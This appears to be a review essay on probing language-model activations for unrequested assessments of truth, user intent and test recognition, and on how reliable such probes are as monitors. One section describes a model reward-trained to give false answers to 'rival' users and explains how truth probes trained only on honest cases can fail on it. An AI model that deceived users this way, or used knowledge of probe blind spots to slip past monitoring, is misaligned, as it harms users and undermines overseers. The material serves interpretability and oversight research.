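# Unrequested internal assessments in language models: truth, intent and testing as monitoring signals

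## What would it mean for a model to assess something unasked?

Suppose someone asks a language model to translate "The city of Riga is in Peru" into Spanish. Riga is the capital of Latvia, but a good translation keeps the mistake, and the task gives the model no reason to point it out. The model outputs a Spanish sentence that puts Riga in Peru. A researcher then copies the numbers that the model computed at the original sentence's full stop and feeds them to a small classifier outside the model. The classifier returns "false", although it receives only these numbers and not the sentence itself.

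The case is invented, but researchers have run similar experiments, including some on other properties, such as what a user intends or whether a conversation is a test. If the model worked out that the sentence was false when neither the instruction nor the task called for it, it made an unrequested assessment. If the information appears, or grows stronger, because the task calls for it, the assessment is task-driven. The difference matters for AI safety because developers would like to monitor models by reading this information from their internal states instead of relying on what the models write.

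### What the classifier reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total at each token position, called the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million unlabeled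 numbers.

A linear probe is a simple way to look for a particular property in those numbers. The researcher collects statements labelled true or false, runs each one through the model, saves an activation and fits a classifier that gives every number in the list a weight. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the logistic form:

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

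Here *h* is the activation, *μ* is the average activation over the training statements, and *w* is the list of weights that the probe learns. The function *σ* converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of 4,096, with *h − μ* equal to (1.0, −0.5, 2.0) and *w* equal to (0.4, 1.2, −1.1). The weighted sum is 0.4 − 0.6 − 2.2 = −2.4, and *σ*(−2.4) is about 0.08, so the probe gives the statement an 8% chance of being true. Researchers call *w*, which is an arrow in the space of activations, the truth direction. A simpler way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activation of false statements from the average activation of true ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that this method classifies statements about as accurately as the logistic fit.

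Researchers often report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.0. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks the cases backwards. Poulis and colleagues got this result in layers 4 to 10 of Llama when they trained probes on plain city statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A probe that is so consistently wrong has found a systematic pattern other than truth in the activations.

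### Decodable, computed unasked, used

The statement that the model noticed the error in the Riga case combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the falsehood is decodable, which means that an outside classifier can recover it from the activations. A high AUROC on statements outside the training set is enough to show this, but it does not show where the information came from, because the wording alone may give the answer away. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this for truth with classifiers that were given only the words of a statement, without access to any model. When trained on statements about which number is larger and tested on statements about what Spanish words mean, the wording classifier scored 0.49, which is chance. The published probes of Marks and Tegmark scored 0.97 on the same transfer. Nothing in the letters of "Riga is in Peru"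 marks the sentence as false either, so a probe that succeeds on cities outside its training set is using geography that the model has stored. The evidence is less clear for recognition of tests. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that surface form largely separates the two classes in the test set commonly used for it. A direction built to carry no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

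A stronger claim is that the model computed the property without being asked. Supporting it requires activations from a situation where no one has requested the property and the model could do its task well without it. A probe that works after the words "Is this statement true?" does not support this claim. To avoid priming their models to consider truth, Marks and Tegmark gave them bare statements, without the worked examples of true/false labelling used elsewhere in their study. Bare statements still differ from the Riga case, where the model is doing a competing task.

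To show that the model uses the information, someone has to change the activation and see whether the output changes too. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore classes probing as a correlational method. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, while it was under instructions to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of recurring components. They ranked the components by how closely each lined up with a truth probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's True/False answer responded to it. Only 12 of the top 100 components appeared on both lists. Removing components that were on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%,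 compared with 1% for random components, so much of what the probe read had little to do with the answer.

Whole models can also fail to use information that they represent. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants) and their assistant versions. Probes decoded the truth of negated statements at or near ceiling in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. How accurately a probe reads information also doesn't show how much the probe's direction influences the model's answers. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered a true-or-false bit with an AUROC of 1.000, but steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations) along the probe's direction changed the model's answers less than steering along a direction that read the bit less accurately.

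In these experiments, the model was answering the same question that the probe was about, so the results separate "decodable" from "used" but don't show whether a model assesses something unasked. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. Llama 3 8B completed sentences about which language a person speaks, after reading other sentences. When two preceding sentences were false rather than true, the probability of the correct language fell by a factor of about 4.5. Steering from "false" towards "true" tended to raise it again. Nobody had asked the model to judge anything. The correct language differs from person to person, so the steering cannot have worked by favouring one particular word, but it may only have strengthened whichever answer the model already favoured.

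### Why the order of question and statement matters

The models in these experiments use causal attention: each token position can draw on earlier positions and never on later ones. The activation at position *i* is a function of tokens 1 to *i* and of nothing else. Consider two prompts:

- The city of Riga is in Peru. Is this true?
- The city of Riga is in Peru. Translate this into Spanish.

When two prompts begin with the same statement and differ only in the question that follows, every activation on the statement is the same in both. The question cannot have caused anything a probe finds there, so experimenters can rule out this kind of request by putting the statement first.

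When the question comes before the statement, the guarantee no longer holds, because an earlier instruction can shape every activation on the statement, and often does. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the truth directions for the two versions were almost at right angles in some layers. In deployed assistants, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) nearly always precede whatever the user writes. If the system prompt includes an instruction to watch for falsehoods, a later assessment would count as requested, even if the user asked only for a translation.

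Causal attention also determines where to place the probe. The statement about Riga becomes false only at the token "Peru", so researchers usually read the last token of the statement or the full stop after it. Later positions, in the question or at the start of the answer, have access to both the statement and the request, so a probe there cannot separate their influences. Laubrock's truth probes read the last position of the whole prompt, which suited a study of how models answer but does not show what they compute unasked.

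A model that has seen many quiz questions in training may assess a false statement in preparation for the question that usually follows that type of statement. This still counts as unrequested because no instruction caused it. But the habit would be tied to text that looks like a quiz, so the model might not assess the same statement when it appears in the middle of a contract.

### Reasons to expect such assessments, and reasons to doubt them

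Language models first learn by predicting the next token of ordinary text. Nothing in that objective mentions truth, so why would a model track it? Ravfogel and colleagues offer an answer: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Imagine documents that each make two claims. In a share *ρ* of them both claims are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first claim is correct has to hedge on the second, and can give the right answer a probability of only about *ρ*. A model that checks the first claim against its stored facts can tell which type of document it is processing. When the number of possible answers is large, the check lowers the prediction loss on the second claim by the binary entropy of *ρ*:

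$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

The incentive is a full bit at *ρ* = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at *ρ* = 0.99. Even at *ρ* = 0.99, small models developed a linear separation between true and false. They memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training data, and the separation appeared abruptly after around 7,500. Models trained only on true documents had developed no such separation by the end of training.

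The evidence that real text has this structure is weaker. In a corpus of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two event mentions from the same article were both "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict (0.0009 against 0.00044). These mentions are only a rough proxy for false claims, since an article can correctly report that something did not happen.

The same reasoning extends to the speaker and the situation. A careless author makes further mistakes, and an exam question continues with answer options. Someone planning a burglary who asks about locks will probably write a different next message than a locksmith would. Knowing any of these hidden facts would make later tokens easier to predict. This claim extrapolates from the argument about truth and should be tested separately.

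Training can also install information that is useless for predicting the very next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) splits the training signal for an activation into exactly three parts. The first comes from predicting the next token, and the second, called pre-caching, comes from later tokens that draw on this position. The third, circuit sharing, arises because a model applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps in one place also runs in places where it does not. Circuit sharing bears most directly on the Riga case, because if computing truth is useful in an argument or a quiz, the same machinery may run during a translation. For current commercial systems, Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its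 Claude models can activate concepts unrelated to their outputs.

One reason to doubt that a model would assess something unasked is that its residual stream has a fixed width, so an unneeded judgement takes up room that something else could use. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained models with the training signal from later tokens blocked. In models the size of GPT-2, they found little sign of computation reserved for later tokens, because most of what helped those tokens was already useful for the next one. Reserved computation grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. That is small by current standards, so the objection is probably weaker now. But information that arises as a by-product may be of poor quality. Rofin and colleagues trained a model on the board game Othello and found that it represented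 squares with no bearing on the next legal move, though less well than squares that mattered.

A harder objection is that tracking plausibility may help a model predict text as much as tracking truth does. "Riga is in Peru" is both false and an unlikely string of words. Marks and Tegmark measured how closely truth and plausibility correlate in LLaMA-2-70B. On plain city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the model gave to the text, so a probe that detected only plausibility would look like an excellent truth probe. On negated statements, the correlation was −0.63. For example, the model rated "France" the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". Negated statements can therefore distinguish truth from plausibility, but not from what most of the training text asserts. In the toy world of Ravfogel and colleagues, those last two are the same, because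 "true" means the answer that is frequent for a given subject.

It seems reasonable to expect a model to make unrequested assessments of properties that take little computation and often help prediction, and to make weak ones or none of other properties. The truth of a simple geographical claim is a good candidate, much better than whether a long financial report is misleading, but a safety team would care far more about the report.

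### Why monitoring depends on the answer

A monitor has to work in ordinary use, where people ask for translations, code and summaries, and hardly anyone asks the model whether a sentence is true or whether the conversation looks like a test. If the signal exists only on request, the monitor will not find it there, even if the probe did well in the laboratory. The developer could add the request to every prompt, but this would alter the activations that the monitor reads and make the results depend on the exact wording. In Noël's experiments on test recognition, two directions built from the same wording on different items were almost identical (a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction), while two built from different wordings of the same contrast had a similarity of only 0.37. A probe fitted to prompts that ask for a judgement may therefore miss the assessment when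 the model makes it unasked.

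## How can an experiment tell an unasked assessment from an asked one?

An experimenter who wants to know what a request adds has to change the request and keep the statements the same. Take 1,000 short statements about cities, half of them true, and give each one to a model under three different instructions:

- Count the letters in the following sentence.
- Translate the following sentence into Spanish.
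- Say whether the following sentence is true.

Counting the letters in a statement requires neither understanding it nor assessing whether it is true. Translating it requires understanding it, and judging it requires both. The instruction comes before the statement because a later instruction could not change the activations on the statement.

The experimenter saves the activation at the statement's full stop, trains one probe per task and tests each probe on the activations from every task. This gives nine AUROCs. In an extra run, the statement comes first, which provides a baseline without any request.

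Some details can spoil the design. If a city appears in both the training and the test statements, the probe may recognise the city. If false statements are longer on average, the probe can use length to tell them from true ones. The model also has to follow the instruction, because otherwise it will look the same under all three tasks. The probe should not read the position where the model is about to answer "true" or "false".

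### What the results could look like

The numbers in this table are invented. They show AUROCs for six of the possible comparisons under three different explanations.

| Probe trained on → tested on | Unrequested assessment | Task-driven assessment | Mere correlate of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging → judging | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Translating → translating | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Counting → counting | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
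| Judging → counting | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Counting → judging | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Counting → counting, on statements that sound wrong but are true, or sound right but are false | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

If the model assesses truth whatever its task, a truth probe trained while the model counts letters will work on both letter counting and judging. If the model assesses truth only when asked, only a probe trained on judging will work, and only on that task.

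A probe that detects how plausible a sentence sounds (the last column) will pass every cross-task test, because a sentence sounds equally plausible whether the model is counting its letters or translating it. Swapping tasks therefore can't separate truth from a correlate of truth. Separating truth from plausibility requires statements on which they differ, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", which sounds right to many people but is false (the capital is Canberra). On such statements, the plausibility probe ranks false ones above true ones. Sentence polarity, meaning whether a statement contains a word like "not", must be separated from truth in the same way.

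Real results will probably be mixed. An AUROC of 0.80 on the counting task and 0.97 on the judging task would suggest that the model makes some assessment unasked and a better one on request. The distance between the true and false groups is also worth reporting, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. If both tasks give 0.99, the groups may still lie much further apart on the judging task.

Probes might also work well when trained and tested on the same task, while a probe trained on the judging task scores only 0.55 on the counting task. The model would then have made the assessment unasked, but represented it along a different direction from the one it uses when asked.

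### Networks keep information that their task does not need

Suppose the counting probe scores 0.93 and passes the plausibility test. Experiments on older and much smaller networks suggest that how much the model must have computed to produce that result depends on the property being probed.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one group only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. A probe then classified the tense of other sentences with 82.2% accuracy in the simplest network, where guessing would give 50%. When the same network was trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy was 82.4%.

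Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which earlier training on ordinary text had produced. With random initial vectors, the simplest network's accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. The same difficulty is greater with a language model, because its pretraining covers so many kinds of text that a researcher can rarely say which past task made a property useful.

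To remove this influence, Ravichander and colleagues built an artificial task from strings of the letters a, b and c. The network received two strings and had to decide whether they began with the same letter, which was always a or b. The researchers inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings, so its presence was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with fewer units, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep irrelevant information that smaller ones drop.

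These results make unrequested information in a large model less surprising and, at least for properties visible in the input, less impressive. The c was already in the string, so the network only had to retain it. To recognize that "Riga is in Peru" is false, a model has to use geographical knowledge it has stored. An experiment on unrequested assessment should therefore use properties that the model has to work out, or it will mostly measure how well the model retains its input.

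### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A probe is also trained, so with enough weights and examples it can learn regularities that the model never explicitly represented. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only succeed by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its score on the part-of-speech task minus its score on the control task.

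A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's high score on real parts of speech is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes, because that probe could learn nearly any labelling of words.

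The same check showed a clear difference between a trained network and an untrained one, although on accuracy alone training seemed to add almost nothing. Probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. Selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, where the probe seems to have relied more on recognising words.

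For truth, the random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs across statements, such as the country, so that every statement about Peru counts as "true" and every statement about Latvia as "false". If each statement gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new statements, and the control score will be at chance however much the probe memorised. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to positions in a text. Its probes separate hidden states that lead to success from those that lead to failure, but a probe could score well just by inferring a state's position and using that position's success rate. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves that position's success rate. In Llama 3.1 8B,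 the real probes beat the shuffled version by 0.284 AUROC on average, so they detected more than position.

High selectivity doesn't prove that a probe has found a representation of truth. A probe that responds to plausible wording would also score much better on the real labels than on random ones, because plausibility is in the activations and correlates with truth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far, in the case of truth, when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Comparison with random labels rules out memorising by the probe, but it doesn't rule out a correlate of truth, and it can't show whether anyone's request produced the information.

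There are also objections to the method itself. Hewitt and Liang argued that only the probe can learn a control task, because the labels are random. But in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the random labels as too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is to memorise each word's tag.

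The problem that control tasks address was small in some recent work. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502 on a parity task with a baseline of 0.5, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997. It is harder to determine what a successful probe has found.

### When two labels agree on every training example

*The Truth Was Never Gone*, by Dylan Jayabahu, shows why a truth probe trained on honest answers can fail badly when it is applied where the model may be lying. A developer who wants a lie detector may train one this way because they usually have many examples of honest answers and few or no confirmed lies.

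The experiment is a game in which the system prompt contains the value of an "access flag", either 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a single letter according to a code in the user's message, and the code changes on every trial, so the letter alone does not reveal the value.

| User | Flag | True answer | Prescribed answer |
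|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the true answer and the prescribed answer are the same. A probe trained only on ally trials therefore gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the true answer or the prescribed one, so the training data cannot show which it has learned to detect. Testing the probe on held-out ally trials does not solve this problem, called label aliasing, because the labels match there too.

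For rivals, the two labels are always opposite, and an exact result follows. Training a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" on the ally trials is the same calculation, so both give every rival trial the same score. Let *s*₁ be the score of a random rival trial in which the flag is 1, and *s*₀ the score of one in which it is 0. The AUROC for truth is the probability that *s*₁ is higher than *s*₀. For the prescribed answer, the positive cases are the trials in which the flag is 0, so the AUROC is the probability that *s*₀ is higher. Counting ties as one half in both cases gives:

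$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) = 1 - P(s_1 > s_0) = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

For example, suppose that two trials with flag 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with flag 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The flag-1 trial scores higher in one of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. The two AUROCs always sum to one, whatever the model has learned. Reporting that a truth probe scored far below chance is therefore equivalent to reporting that a prescribed-answer probe scored far above it.

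Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave false answers to rivals on every evaluated trial. The truth could still be decoded from the last layer on rival trials, where a probe trained on ally and rival trials together, with the true value as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three training runs. A probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on the same activations. That low score alone could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

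Aliasing can cause such a reversal but does not always do so. Two other reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the flag, and their probes trained on ally trials still ranked the truth well above chance, at 0.815 and 0.969. Flipping the sign of a reversed probe would not fix it in general, because it would then rank the ally trials backwards. In four reward-trained models, the directions from ally-only and mixed training had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59 in the late layers, so mixed training found a substantially different direction.

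Jayabahu's mixed training used about 700 examples and the ally-only training about 350, with no comparison at equal numbers. The experiment therefore shows that the true value was still there, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels and how much from more data. Mixed training also needs labelled examples of deception, which a developer doesn't have if its model has never been caught lying.

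The most serious limit is that the prompt states the flag, so the mixed probe may be reading a retained copy of the input, much like the probe that detected the letter c. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model had to work out the flag by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a stated flag was readable by layer 4. The delay is good evidence that the probe was reading a computed result. However, none of the tested models reliably deceived rivals in this version, so nobody has yet shown a nearly complete reversal in a model that lies reliably about a fact it had to infer.

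In all these trials the user was asking for the flag, so the game tests what a probe measures but can't show what a model assesses unasked. Its lesson still applies to the three-task experiment. Under the judging task, true statements always lead to the answer "yes", so a probe trained there may detect the coming "yes" rather than truth. Asking "Is this false?" on half of the trials and changing the answer code from trial to trial would fix this, because truth, answer and output letter would no longer coincide.

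### Refitted and frozen probes

In the three-task design, the researcher can either refit the probe for each task or freeze it after training on one, a choice that Jayabahu's work also examines. Refitting means training a separate probe on each task, judging or counting, and testing it on that same task, while a frozen probe is trained on judging and then tested on counting. If refitted probes give different scores, the model's activations may have changed, or the training may have settled on a different direction.

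Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different system prompts about how to treat rivals, without changing the model's weights. A probe trained on one prompt's ally trials was frozen and applied to the other 14 prompts, where its AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Probes refitted on each prompt's ally trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, but this wider range doesn't necessarily reflect an effect of wording on the model. On one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival-trial activations, so the difference came from the probes. Testing on honest examples had not distinguished the two, since both classified held-out ally trials perfectly.

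Frozen probes aren't better in general, though. When Jayabahu applied a direction trained on stated flags to inferred flags in a reward-trained Gemma model, its score fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. A low score from a frozen probe can mean that the information is gone or that it now lies along another direction. A high score from a refitted probe shows that the information is present, but not that a monitor trained elsewhere would find it, so readers need both scores.

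### Interference as a behavioural test

Psychologists have studied unrequested assessment in people for years without access to anything like activations. They use a variant of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" and slow down when the ink is a different colour, because they can't help reading the word. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann introduced the epistemic Stroop task in 2009 to test whether people also judge sentences involuntarily. Participants read sentences such as "Soft soap is edible" one word at a time and said whether the last word was spelled correctly. They took longer to answer "correct" when the sentence was false, although its truth was irrelevant to the spelling.

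In *Can readers ignore implausibility?*, Isberner and Richter asked about colour, which has even less to do with meaning than spelling does. Their 67 participants read pairs of sentences such as "Frank has a broken leg. He calls the plumber." and said whether the last word had changed colour. In the plausible version, Frank has a broken pipe. Answering "yes" took 685 milliseconds on average after an implausible ending and 654 after a plausible one. Answering "no" took almost the same time after both, 670 milliseconds after an implausible ending and 667 after a plausible one. The explanation is that an implausible sentence makes readers tend towards "no", which interferes with answering "yes" to an unrelated question.

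Isberner and Richter also checked whether surprise could explain the delay. Some plausible endings were easy to guess ("plumber") and others hard ("tradesman"), but predictability did not significantly change the effect. The evidence from the colour version is not conclusive, because the key interaction missed statistical significance when they analysed it across sentences instead of participants. They suspected that people read less carefully when only the colour mattered, and suggested adding comprehension questions.

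In *More than true or false*, Abendroth and Richter (2026) showed 84 people claims about topics such as vegan diets and biofuels, asked whether the last word was blue, and sometimes checked whether they had followed the content. People took 523 milliseconds to answer "yes" after false claims and 473 after true ones. They were also slower to answer "no" after false claims, so part of the delay may have been a general disruption. In a repeat with 226 people, truth affected only the "yes" responses.

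The claims also differed in whether they agreed with a participant's own opinions. For claims that did, truth made no reliable difference to "yes" responses in either experiment. People's unasked assessments may therefore be closer to judging whether a claim fits their beliefs than whether it is true. A parallel in a language model would be a signal that follows what its training text usually asserts. The effect doesn't depend on one particular set-up, since other versions of the task have used audiovisual material and a probe task that involves no evaluation, as Wertgen and Richter (2020) note in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*.

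This design has an advantage over a probe for studying unrequested assessment, because interference in an unrelated task shows both that the assessment took place without a request and that it affected behaviour. A probe can at most provide evidence that the assessment took place without a request.

No one appears to have run an epistemic Stroop task on a language model. The closest experiments each lack something:

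- *CogBattery* (2026) includes the classic colour-word task in text form. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5% in models when word and colour conflicted, and from 97.6% to 92.5% in people. The interference comes from the meaning of a word, and no statement is true or false.
- In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), prompts gave familiar words new definitions, and the usual meaning still interfered. This again concerns word meaning.
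- Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, mixed arithmetic problems into sentences. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini then made more mistakes on implausible sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", relative to plausible ones. But the models had to answer questions about what the sentences meant, so comprehension was part of the task.
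- *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) comes nearest. Two Qwen models judged whether arguments were logically valid, and steering along a plausibility direction changed their judgements. This shows that plausibility can leak into a judgement about something else. Validity is itself an evaluation, though, and a close relative of plausibility, unlike the colour of a word.

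A proper version for language models would be easy to run. The experimenter would present "The city of Riga is in Peru." and then ask, "Does the last word begin with P? Answer yes or no." For other statements the correct answer would be "no", and each answer would be correct for as many true statements as false ones. A model has no reaction time comparable to a person's, but the experimenter can read the probability it gives to each answer. If the model gave a correct "yes" a probability of 99% after true statements and 96% after false ones (invented figures), the falsehood would be making "no" more likely.

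The experimenter would then replace "yes" and "no" with letters whose meanings change, to test whether the pull depends on those two words. Adding false statements that sound right would test whether the pull reflects plausibility rather than truth. Steering along a truth direction should strengthen or weaken the pull if the pull depends on that direction. A clear positive result would be stronger evidence than any probe score, but a null result would be hard to interpret, because a model might assess the statement without the assessment affecting an unrelated answer.

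### Controls and what they leave open

Each control deals with a particular doubt, so a convincing study has to combine several of them.

| Control | Rival explanation it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statement before the instruction | The instruction produced the information | How a request would change the assessment |
| Same statements under counting, translating and judging, with probes swapped between tasks | The signal appears only when someone asks for a judgement | Correlates of truth that are the same under every task |
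| True statements that sound wrong and false ones that sound right | The probe detects plausibility | Other correlates, such as what most training text asserts |
| Random labels attached to recurring words, countries or positions | The probe memorised the items | Whether the probe found truth or a correlate, and whether the model uses it |
| Untrained network as a baseline | The input and the architecture are enough to explain the score | Which part of training produced the information |
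| Training data in which the property cannot help | The network's task required the property | Whether earlier training, or simple retention of the input, explains the result |
| Training on honest and deceptive examples together, with changing answer codes | The probe detects the prescribed answer or the output letter | Other labels that still coincide, and what to do without labelled deception |
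| Frozen probe reported beside refitted ones | A change in the fitted probe passes for a change in the model | Whether a low frozen score means lost information or a new direction |
| Facts that the model must infer | The probe reads a copy of the prompt | Whether the model uses the result |
| Epistemic Stroop task | The assessment has no effect on behaviour | Whether truth, plausibility or prior belief causes the interference; results for language models are missing |

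## Do models separate true from false statements while only reading them?

Models do separate true from false statements about simple facts. When a small open model reads statements like "The city of Paris is in France." with no instruction before or after them, a linear probe at the full stop can distinguish the true ones from the false ones almost perfectly. It is less clear how far this extends beyond simple facts, and whether the probe detects truth or something that usually correlates with it.

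### Early probes and their trouble with "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on the activations that models computed for true and false statements about six topics, such as cities and animals. After training on several topics, the network could classify statements about a topic left out of training. They called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, although the models were mostly reading prepared statements, not lying. Burns and colleagues got a similar result without labels for which statements were true. Their method takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction in the activations along which the two members of each pair are far apart.

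Marks and Tegmark then moved to simpler, unambiguous statements. To decide which activations to probe, they gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced single activations with ones from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing activations at the statement's last word or full stop pushed the model towards "TRUE", so information about the whole statement seems to collect there. Although this prompt asked about truth, they used bare statements for the probes. *The Geometry of Truth* reports that probes trained on plain and negated statements about cities classified negated statements about Spanish words with 96% accuracy in the 13B model and 99% in the 70B model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a classifier given only the wording scored 50% on the same transfer.

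Whether the training data included negated statements affected how well probes worked. Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes on sentences containing "not" and found that they failed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss in accuracy at roughly 20%. The probes may therefore have detected something that accompanies truth only in sentences without "not".

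Bürger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a model can have two truth-related directions. Along a general direction *g*, true statements always lie on the same side. Along a polarity-dependent direction *q*, true and false statements change sides when the sentence contains "not". Let *τ* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it. Each activation is then roughly:

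$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, g + \tau p\, q$$

Subtracting the average false activation from the average true one gives 2(*g* + *q*) for sentences without "not" and 2(*g* − *q*) for sentences with it. A probe built this way from plain sentences alone uses the direction *g* + *q*. On negated sentences, its average score for true statements exceeds its average score for false ones by:

$$(g+q)\cdot 2(g-q) = 2\left(\lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert q\rVert^2\right)$$

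The ranking is right if *g* is longer than *q* and reversed if *q* is longer. Training on both types of sentence avoids the problem, because *q* then cancels out of the average.

Poulis and colleagues measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, *q* explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and *g* about 10%, which fits the reversed ranking of negated statements in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12, the only layer that Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, *g* explained more than *q*, so the two-direction picture seems to describe an intermediate stage of the computation.

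Marks and Tegmark compared the directions that separate true from false city statements in LLaMA-2-13B, one for plain statements and one for negated statements. The two directions were opposite in the early layers, then at right angles, and finally the same. The formula also accounts for the right angle, since *g* + *q* and *g* − *q* are perpendicular exactly when *g* and *q* have the same length.

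Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but polarity alone cannot explain why the probe ranked some statements in the negated test set above others, because they all contain "not". The probe must have responded to something that varies among them, probably whether the city and the country belong together. Marks and Tegmark suggest a feature of this kind, which they call "close association". In "The city of Paris is not in France", the association is strong but the statement is false. If this interpretation is right, the early layers have already linked Paris with France but have not yet applied the "not".

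Probes don't necessarily handle negation better in larger models. *How High Is 0.6?* reproduces figures from *The Geometry of Truth* showing that probes trained only on plain city statements classified 75% of negated ones correctly in the 13B model and 37% in the 70B model.

### How many steps can a model check while reading?

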